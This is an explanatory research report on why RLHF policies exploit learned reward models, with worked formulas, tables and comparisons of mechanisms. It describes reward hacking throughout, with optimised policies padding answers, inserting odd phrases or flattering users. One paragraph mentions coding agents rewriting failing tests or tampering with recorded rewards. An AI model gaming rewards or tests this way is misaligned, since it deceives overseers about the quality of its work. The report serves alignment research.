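# Why language models exploit learned rewards: out-of-distribution scores and spurious features

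## What is reward exploitation in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most people can say which of two replies they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply. Developers collect many of these choices, fit a scoring model to them, and then train the language model to score well. The score is an imperfect measure of quality. Reward exploitation happens when the language model raises its score through errors in the scoring model, without a matching improvement in quality.

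Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and optimised some of them heavily against the scoring model to test the effect. One over-trained model settled into an odd style that earned high scores but that people disliked. It summarised a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summary of an unrelated post, about a worker's replacement who watched Netflix all day, also included "stubbornly postponees" and ended with "pls halp".

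### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have fine-tuned on examples written by people, so it already writes passable answers. This starting model is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the actions, which here is the language model that training will change.

The developers sample several responses to each prompt and ask people to compare them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, labellers picked the best of four responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time for OpenAI's InstructGPT models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Both methods produce preference data, which consists of pairs of responses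 to the same prompt, each labelled with the one the person preferred. The labels are noisy; InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a real pair of responses to a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The labeller preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't record which of these properties led to the choice.

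Next the developers build the reward model. They take a copy of the language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, the score r. They then fit the scores to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

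Suppose the reward model gives y1 a score of 2 and y2 a score of 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 labellers in 100 will choose y1. A gap of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives 95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the response the labeller chose. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they chose the other.

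The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same 73 in 100, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the fit, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, purely as a convention.

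The number that comes out is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality it should measure.

### Two ways of raising the score

With a reward model in hand, the developers can drop the labellers. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard objective also subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

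maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy π is trained to maximize the average proxy reward over prompts x and its own responses y, minus β times its distance from the reference policy π_ref. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference policy to write some response, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.1 that response loses 0.46 points of reward. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this KL penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

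Best-of-n is a cruder way of optimising the same score, and it changes no weights. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The standard formula for the KL divergence of the kept responses from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, this gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The method is useful for research because if answers get worse as n grows, the fault has to lie in the score, whereas a reinforcement-learning run can go wrong for many other reasons, such as a bad learning rate.

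### The overoptimisation curve

Observing exploitation requires the true reward at every stage of training, and paying people to supply it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead simulated the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

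The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. Overoptimisation is the name for that last stage, where the proxy reward still rises while the true reward goes down. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold curves well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
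- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

(This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, its starting value, at twice that distance. The researchers settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so the fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction. They are more cautious about the reinforcement-learning formula, which cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

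Larger reward models did better, with β falling smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more preference data raised gold scores and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores. The gain came from new comparisons rather than longer training, since one pass over four times as much data helped a lot, while four passes over the same data added nothing.

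Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to over-optimisation. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence about policies in general. The researchers ran most of the reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, having found that adding one had much the same effect as stopping training early.

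The gold model, which stands in for human judges, is the same kind of network as the proxies, so the experiment cannot reveal errors they share. In the conference version of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and probably a worse one as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The basic pattern does not depend on the simulation, though, since Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it with real labellers in 2020. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation. As optimisation increased, they liked them less than the reward model's scores predicted, and eventually those scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

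*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes another check that needs no gold model. Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised against one. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic.

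Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the n at which best-of-n reached its peak gold reward. That peak grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only about 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fits almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

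Aouad and colleagues' theory also gives a rule for how far to optimise. The KL divergence that a dataset can support grows only with log M, and optimising further risks overoptimisation. Their tests of best-of-n and an idealised form of KL-penalised training agreed with the theory, but they did not train a policy.

A reward model that scores well on held-out pairs can still be exploited. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak evidence for it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that judge pairs of stories, some after reasoning and others at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of story pairs. But when the judges chose between a policy's own stories during training, the ones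 that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points (the scale used for chess players) and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference.

A faulty reward model does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-n does no harm however large n gets. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy must eventually lower the true reward. Under other conditions, the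 true reward can improve throughout or fall from the start. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors fall on the responses that optimisation favours.

### Which failures count

This report is about errors in rewards that a model learned from preference data. The literature often uses "reward hacking" for a much wider family of failures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what the policy exploits, from surface features of a response that go with high scores, such as length or politeness, to the tools, logs and tests through which people check the work. A coding agent might rewrite a failing test, tamper with its recorded reward, or find a gap in a hand-written test. None of these exploits a mistake in a model of human preference, and they need different remedies.

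That still includes cases where the labels themselves are flawed. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it applauded a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if labellers value support too much and accuracy too little. A reward model that perfectly predicted those labellers' preferences would still be wrong about quality. The gold-model design cannot detect this problem because its labels are correct by definition.

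Gao and colleagues suggested two reasons why a reward model's errors occur in the answers that optimisation favours, and illustrated both with answer length. Later papers have taken up one or the other. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that the number of policy tokens with no support in the reward model's training data increases markedly as overoptimisation sets in. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) attributes the problem to properties such as length and style, which affect the learned score but not the true reward.

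According to the out-of-distribution explanation, training moves the policy towards responses unlike any in the preference data. The reward model never learned to score such responses, so it scores some of them far too high, and the policy learns to produce those.

According to the spurious-feature explanation, the reward model learned to reward a feature, such as length, that correlated with people's preferences in the training data but does not make a response better. The policy then gets higher scores by producing more of that feature, even in responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

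## What do the two explanations claim, and what would tell them apart?

Researchers disagree about which mechanism matters more. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* names out-of-distribution errors as a primary cause, while *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* names spurious correlations. Both cite the same 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence. The two claims can both be true, but they call for different remedies. Testing them requires defining "out-of-distribution" more exactly than "unlike the data" and "spurious" more exactly than "not really quality".

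### Where the error lies

Both explanations concern one quantity, the error on a response y to a prompt x:

error(x, y) = proxy reward(x, y) − true reward(x, y)

A positive error means that the reward model overrates the response. Because scores are only relative, subtracting one reward from the other requires a common zero. Gao and colleagues shifted each of their reward models so that the initial policy's responses averaged zero, and put the scores on comparable scales. The choice of zero doesn't affect comparisons between responses. Differences in error between responses matter because optimisation favours the more overrated ones.

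According to the out-of-distribution explanation, the reward model's error is small on average over the preference data but large over the responses that the trained policy writes. Training changes which responses the reward model scores, but not the correct score for each response. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

This needs a criterion for when a response is outside the training distribution. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes one that works token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model learns to predict the next token in the reward model's training responses. A token is supported if this model gives it a probability above zero after the preceding text, and a response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the cutoff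 has to be slightly above zero.

On the spurious-feature explanation, the error is already there among ordinary responses, and it grows with some feature of them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define such a feature by holding everything else fixed. Start with a list of features, such as length, expressed confidence and flattery. Take responses to one prompt that match on every feature but length. If their average true reward is the same whatever their length, then length is spurious. In symbols, with R for the true reward and φ1 to φK for the features, feature φi is spurious if

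E[R | x, φ1, …, φK] is the same for every value of φi

Whether length counts as spurious depends on which features are on the list. If the list omits informativeness, length will count as relevant, because longer answers tend to contain more information and so have a higher average true reward. Lamparth and colleagues accept this consequence and call their definition conservative. The result also depends on which responses go into the average. Length might be spurious among answers of 150 to 250 words but matter a great deal among answers of 2,000 words.

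A reward model can come to reward a spurious feature even when every label reflects quality alone. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case where a hidden factor raises both the quality of a response's content and its length, but preference depends only on the content. A regression on length and a noisy measure of content gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length carries some information about content that the noisy measure misses. With an exact measure of content, length would add no information and its weight would be zero.

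In this simulation, a model that uses length predicts new preferences of the same kind better than one that ignores it, so the spurious weight isn't a failure to fit the data. The weight causes errors when something makes responses longer without improving their content.

### The same error under both descriptions

A small calculation shows how the two explanations can coincide. Suppose that every response in a preference dataset has between 150 and 300 words, that the two responses in each pair differ by 50 words, and that the longer one wins 60 percent of the time. Take the simplest possible reward model, whose score is a weight w times the number of words. As Liu and colleagues point out, fitting the Bradley–Terry model with a linear score amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Here the only difference is 50 words, so the best w makes the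 predicted win rate match the observed one:

sigmoid(50w) = 0.6, so w = ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 50 = 0.405 / 50 ≈ 0.008 per word

If this model compares a 1,000-word response with a 200-word one, a pair unlike any in the data, the gap in scores is 800 × 0.0081, or about 6.5. Since sigmoid(6.5) is 0.998, the model predicts that the longer response will win 99.8 percent of the time. Each extra 50 words multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 800 extra words, or sixteen such steps, turn the even odds of two equally long responses into odds of more than 650 to 1.

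Whether the feature or the extrapolation is at fault depends on why the longer responses won, which the labels don't record. Perhaps the labellers always chose the more informative answer, and that answer happened to be the longer one 60 percent of the time. Then length is spurious, and the reward model is wrong even at ordinary lengths. Given a 200-word answer and the same answer with 50 words of filler added, it predicts that labellers will prefer the padded version 60 percent of the time, when they would be indifferent at best. The reward model learned this correlation from the data and extrapolated it to give the 1,000-word answer an extreme score, so both explanations apply to that answer.

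Or perhaps people want fuller answers, up to 300 words, and gain nothing from further length. In that case the reward model is right everywhere in the data. The correct probability that people prefer the 1,000-word answer to the 200-word one is 69 percent, because only the two 50-word steps from 200 to 300 words add value. The model predicts 99.8 percent because it extrapolates the effect of length beyond 300 words. The two cases give the same labels, the same w and the same accuracy on held-out pairs, and they give a policy the same incentive to write 1,000-word answers.

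The final layer of a real reward model is linear in an internal representation much richer than a word count. In LLaMA 7B, for instance, this representation has 4,096 numbers. Such a model could learn a length effect that levels off at 300 words. But if the data contain no responses longer than that, a curve that levels off and a line that keeps rising fit equally well. This problem is called underspecification, and adding more pairs of the same lengths won't fix it.

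Published cases show the same overlap. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which looks like a spurious feature. But the same case study analyses how the policy's distribution shifted during training, and it found that responses that exploited the reward model differed from normal ones in the policy's internal activations. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models easily picked up non-causal features, and removing those features from the input eliminated some of the problems. The paper still describes the resulting harm, policies with high learned rewards and poor true ones, as an out-of-distribution effect.

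*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a formal reason why the two explanations overlap. To learn what each feature contributes, a reward model needs data in which every combination of features has some chance of appearing. When features are strongly correlated, some combinations are rare, so the data cover them poorly. For example, complete answers are usually long, so the data contain few answers that are both complete and concise, and little evidence about whether readers value the completeness or the length.

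They tested this with real responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on datasets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. They then tested the models on new pairs from the same distribution and on pairs whose two scores were negatively correlated.

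| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The stronger the correlation in training, the more accuracy the models lost when it reversed, while their accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changed. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. Some of the loss had another cause, since accuracy dropped by almost five points even with no correlation in training. Neither feature was spurious, because both counted towards the true reward. The experiment shows that reward models have trouble separating correlated features, a broader problem than rewarding a spurious one.

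If any unusual combination of features counts as out of distribution, then every exploited spurious feature is also an out-of-distribution failure, and no experiment could count against that explanation. Researchers therefore have to fix what counts as within the data's support before they run the test. In the length example, a 1,000-word answer is outside the support, but a long, poor answer of up to 300 words is within it, because the longer response lost 40 percent of the comparisons and the data contain many such answers.

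### Extremal and causal Goodhart

The distinction is older than RLHF for language models. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens, two of which correspond closely to the two explanations.

Extremal Goodhart is a more general form of the out-of-distribution explanation. Selecting for high values of a measure leads into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Sometimes the learned relationship was only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, and sometimes the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

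In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching them more. If a reward model has learned to reward length, a policy can raise its score by padding its answers without making them better.

Gao and colleagues give two examples about answer length that match these two forms. In the extremal example, longer answers are better throughout the training data but stop being better at some length beyond it. In the causal example, informativeness makes answers both longer and better, so adding length alone doesn't improve them.

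Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme also suggests that best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ. They use "causal Goodhart" only for interventions that change the measure, not for selection among existing cases. Best-of-n only selects, so if the reference policy's longer answers tend to be more informative, choosing long answers still favors informative ones to some extent. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, so it can make answers longer without making them more informative. A spurious feature should therefore do less damage under best-of-n, at least until n is large enough that the samples include rare answers that are long but uninformative.

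The shape of the overoptimisation curve may be a clue as well. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The true reward lags behind the proxy but never falls. This is regressional Goodhart, the mildest of the four forms. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolating within data and extrapolating beyond them.

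Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to behave much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so they attributed the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. If they are right, out-of-distribution errors are the main source of overoptimisation.

The researchers expected this attribution to hold but didn't test it separately. It also holds only if extra amounts of the spurious feature are harmless, and too much length does harm. The same researchers mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Among answers so long that readers dislike them, length is no longer spurious under Lamparth and colleagues' definition. It has become relevant, because extra length now makes an answer worse, whereas the reward model learned to score longer answers higher.

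### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the result to expect from each test if only one of the two mechanisms were at work.

| Test | Only out-of-distribution errors | Only a spurious feature | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | High | High, since the feature predicts these labels too | **Same** |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Falls as responses leave the support | Falls as the policy adds the feature without the quality | **Same** |
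| Adding the feature to an ordinary response without improving it | Score barely changes | Score rises | Different |
| Agreement between separately trained reward models on the overrated responses | Low, since the data leave these scores open | High, since all the models learned the same correlation | Different |
| More preference data of the same kind | Errors shrink as rarer responses turn up | Error stays, since the correlation is still there | Different |
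| Training the reward model on labelled policy responses | Errors shrink, since the new responses join the data | Errors shrink, since the feature now appears in losing responses | **Same** |
| Keeping the policy within the support | Exploitation stops | Exploitation continues | Different |

Developers most often have accuracy on held-out pairs, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) built spurious correlations and covariate shift into separate synthetic datasets, and held-out accuracy was above 96 percent every time. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can establish that removing a bias from a reward model has helped, even if the true reward of every response is known. This is because the outcome also depends on the policy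 that training starts from.

Accuracy on the policy's own responses is more useful if researchers report it separately for supported and unsupported responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports 76 percent on supported responses and 58 percent on unsupported ones, as the out-of-distribution explanation predicts. But unsupported responses may also contain more of whatever feature the reward model overrates. Researchers could test the explanations more fairly by matching the two groups on length and other suspect features, and then comparing long and short responses within the supported group.

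If separately trained reward models disagree about a response that one of them overrates, the preference data probably did not determine its score, which favours the out-of-distribution explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the models may all have learned the same spurious feature, or they may extrapolate in the same way because they started from the same pretrained network. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* warns of the second possibility, that an ensemble of reward models may make consistent errors outside the data.

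More data of the same kind can also help with a spurious feature if the reward model can detect quality directly and some examples have the feature without quality, or the reverse. With enough such examples, the model will learn to separate the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the losses in their experiment as this sort of finite-sample problem. In the simulation with the hidden common cause, no amount of data would help, because the regression never gets a clean measure of content. So the improvement that Gao and colleagues saw with more comparisons fits the out-of-distribution explanation better, but doesn't rule out the spurious-feature explanation.

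The table's entry for labels on policy responses depends on the labellers not sharing the reward model's mistake. If they also prefer padded answers, the new labels will support the reward model's reliance on padding, a spurious feature, but they can still correct scores that were wrong only because the reward model had seen no similar responses.

The usual methods for keeping the policy within the support don't cleanly separate the two explanations. A pessimism penalty, for example, lowers the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) credits such a penalty with catching responses that exploit spurious correlations, which is plausible because a response stuffed with a rewarded feature is often unusual as well. A drop in exploitation under the penalty therefore doesn't show which mechanism was responsible. Exploitation that continues among responses well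 inside the support would be informative, because the out-of-distribution explanation can't account for it.

Editing an ordinary response comes closest to separating the two explanations, because it requires no policy training and the reward model has to extrapolate little. However, it is hard to change only one feature at a time. Adding fifty words of filler makes an answer longer, but also more repetitive and less dense, and a lower score for repetition may hide a preference for length. The edited answer must also still resemble the responses in the preference data, or the test will measure extrapolation.

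## Why would a reward model overrate responses unlike its training data?

A reward model returns a score for any text, including text unlike its training data, and the standard design has no output that shows when a score is a guess. Some guesses are too high and others too low. The out-of-distribution explanation can hold even if the guesses aren't too high on average, because optimisation selects the responses whose scores are too high.

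### How training finds overrated responses

Suppose the policy writes four equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 3.0. The fourth contains an odd phrase that rarely appears in the preference data, and its score is two points too high. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms compare each score with the group average, which is 1.5 here. The update therefore makes the first three responses less likely and the fourth more likely. This makes the odd phrase more common without selecting for quality, since all four responses were equally good.

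A phrase rewarded on one prompt can become more common on other prompts too, because the same weights produce every response. That would explain how "stubbornly postponees" ended up in summaries of unrelated Reddit posts. The next batch contains more responses with the phrase, along with new variations, and the update reinforces the variations that score highest. Over many updates, the policy's responses drift away from the preference data. The policy also stops writing the responses that the reward model underrates, so underrating no longer offsets overrating as it did at the start of training.

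When the objective includes a KL penalty, the end point of this process has a known formula. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as an exponential tilting of the reference policy:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reward model overrates one in every 10,000 of the reference policy's responses by one point and scores all the others equally. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of the overrated responses by e^10, or about 22,000. A fully optimised policy then writes them 69 percent of the time. A held-out test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about two such responses, so misjudging both would hardly change the test accuracy. This is why Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model must be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will lead to, as well as on existing labels.

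Selecting responses by score amplifies any error in the scores, including errors caused by spurious features. On unfamiliar responses, the errors depend on how the network extrapolates, and there is some evidence that weaker networks extrapolate along simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* studied methods with no separate reward model. In these methods, the policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward, which scores a response by how much more likely training has made it. Response length accounted for more of the variation in this score in a 1-billion-parameter model than in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

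### When covariate shift does harm

A reward model that had learned the true reward would score any response correctly, however unlike its training data, so moving away from that data isn't harmful in itself.

Harm can arise because the data contain no responses like those the policy now writes. In the earlier example, no response in the data was longer than 300 words. More data would solve this problem if some of the new pairs contained longer responses.

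A reward model can also overrate unfamiliar responses because it is too simple to represent the true reward. Training then fits it mainly to the regions where data are dense, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses overoptimisation as covariate shift under a misspecified model.

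In the earlier length example, the score is a weight w times the number of words, and people prefer the longer of two ordinary responses 60 percent of the time. Now suppose that one pair in 100 compares a 950-word response with a 1,000-word one, and that people prefer the shorter one 60 percent of the time. The model has to use the same w for both kinds of pair. People prefer the longer response in 59.8 percent of all pairs, so the best w is 0.0079 per word, almost the same as before.

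With a million pairs, 10,000 would show that length counts against very long responses, but the other 990,000 would outweigh them. If the policy then wrote only responses of 950 to 1,000 words, the best w for scoring them would be −0.0081. The reward model's w would have the wrong sign for every response it scored, even though its training data included thousands of similar ones.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama make the same argument for reward models in general. The weights that best fit the reference policy's responses generally stop being the best once the policy has moved. Training may therefore miss the optimal policy even with unlimited preference data. (Their correction is importance weighting, which gives a pair more influence if the current policy would be likely to write it.)

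A small simulation illustrates the problem. Each action is a point on a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model has only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of actions well near the starting policy. As the policy moved away, the model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

Both conditions could apply to language models. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so an unlimited dataset would eventually contain them all, but real datasets have only tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs and lack most unusual responses. Reward models with billions of parameters are also far more flexible than a network with four hidden units. Missing data is therefore probably the more common problem, though nobody can check directly whether a large network can represent human preferences.

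### Supported and unsupported responses

Dai, Chen and colleagues looked for out-of-distribution errors during RLHF in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their token-by-token test of support, described earlier, uses the reward model, which keeps the layer that predicts the next token. They count a response as unsupported if any of its tokens has a probability below 0.0001.

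They used the gold-model design, training proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters on 30,000 pairs labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO and paired the responses it wrote during training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. For each pair, they checked whether the proxy and gold models agreed on which response was better. The earlier figures of 76 and 58 percent come from the first of three runs with different random seeds.

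| Run | Agreement on supported responses | Agreement on unsupported responses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 |

Guessing would give 50 percent agreement. Agreement on supported responses was close to the proxy's accuracy on its test set, and unsupported responses became more common as training went on. The gap is in the same direction across the runs, but its size is uncertain because it is almost twice as large in the first run as in the second.

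Low agreement shows that the proxy's scores contain little information about which response is better, but not that the scores are too high, because the proxy can misrank responses by scoring them too low as well as too high. The evidence for overrating is that the proxy reward kept rising during training while the gold reward fell.

### Giving unsupported tokens the lowest value

Dai and colleagues propose changing how PPO evaluates unfinished responses. PPO normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward that a partial response will eventually earn. When a token is unsupported, their version sets the target for this prediction to a fixed low value, so the policy learns to avoid that token. The value is −15 in the main experiments, which is below anything an ordinary response would get. Supported tokens keep their usual targets, so a response made up of familiar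 tokens is not penalized, even if it is far from what the reference policy would have written.

The researchers proved that, in an idealised version of the method, each update improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. In practice, penalties from −10 to −25 gave similar training curves.

With the remedy, the gold reward kept rising for all three proxy sizes and ended higher than under any of five other methods, most of which overoptimised. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low, whereas it rises sharply in ordinary training. The remedy also avoided overoptimisation when the researchers added 15 percent label noise, although every method then reached a lower gold reward.

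A further experiment replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as the judge and used a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset. This table gives each policy's win rate against the initial policy:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the remedy | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The remedy clearly helped, but the evidence that ordinary PPO overoptimised is weaker, because its win rate fell by only four points. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model. If the model's scores don't match people's preferences even on responses like its training data, avoiding unsupported tokens won't correct them. Unfamiliar prompts are also a problem, because the preference data may not support any response to them.

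### Could length or style explain the gap?

A longer response is more likely to contain an unsupported token. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being unsupported, a 100-token response contains at least one about 10 percent of the time, and a 500-token response about 39 percent. Separating supported from unsupported responses therefore also tends to separate shorter from longer ones. Under ordinary PPO, the method used for the agreement figures, responses grew almost to the maximum length allowed. If the proxy had learned to overrate long responses, that alone could lower its agreement with the gold model on unsupported responses.

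Style raises the same problem. A policy that learns to praise effusively or put every answer in a list may use tokens that are rare in the preference data. Those tokens would then accompany the exploited feature without causing the reward model's error.

Unsupported responses are also more common late in training, when the policy has had many updates in which to find the reward model's mistakes. Agreement could fall late in training even if support had no effect on it. The matched comparison suggested earlier would therefore need to take its supported and unsupported responses from the same training step.

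With the remedy, responses stayed at a moderate length even though the method has no explicit length control. That could mean that very long answers were an out-of-distribution problem, or that the penalty on unsupported tokens indirectly discouraged length. Shorter responses alone don't explain the improvement, because policies trained with a KL penalty, or with the lowest score from several reward models, also wrote shorter responses than ordinary PPO but received less gold reward than policies trained with the remedy.

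### Accuracy and calibration on shifted responses

Researchers can avoid some of these confounds by changing the responses directly, without training a policy. To test a small reward model for summaries, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated the English posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*.

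They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how well the model's stated confidence matches its results. If a well-calibrated model gives its preferred response an 80 percent chance of winning in each of 100 pairs, the preferred response wins about 80 times. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
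| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Posts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

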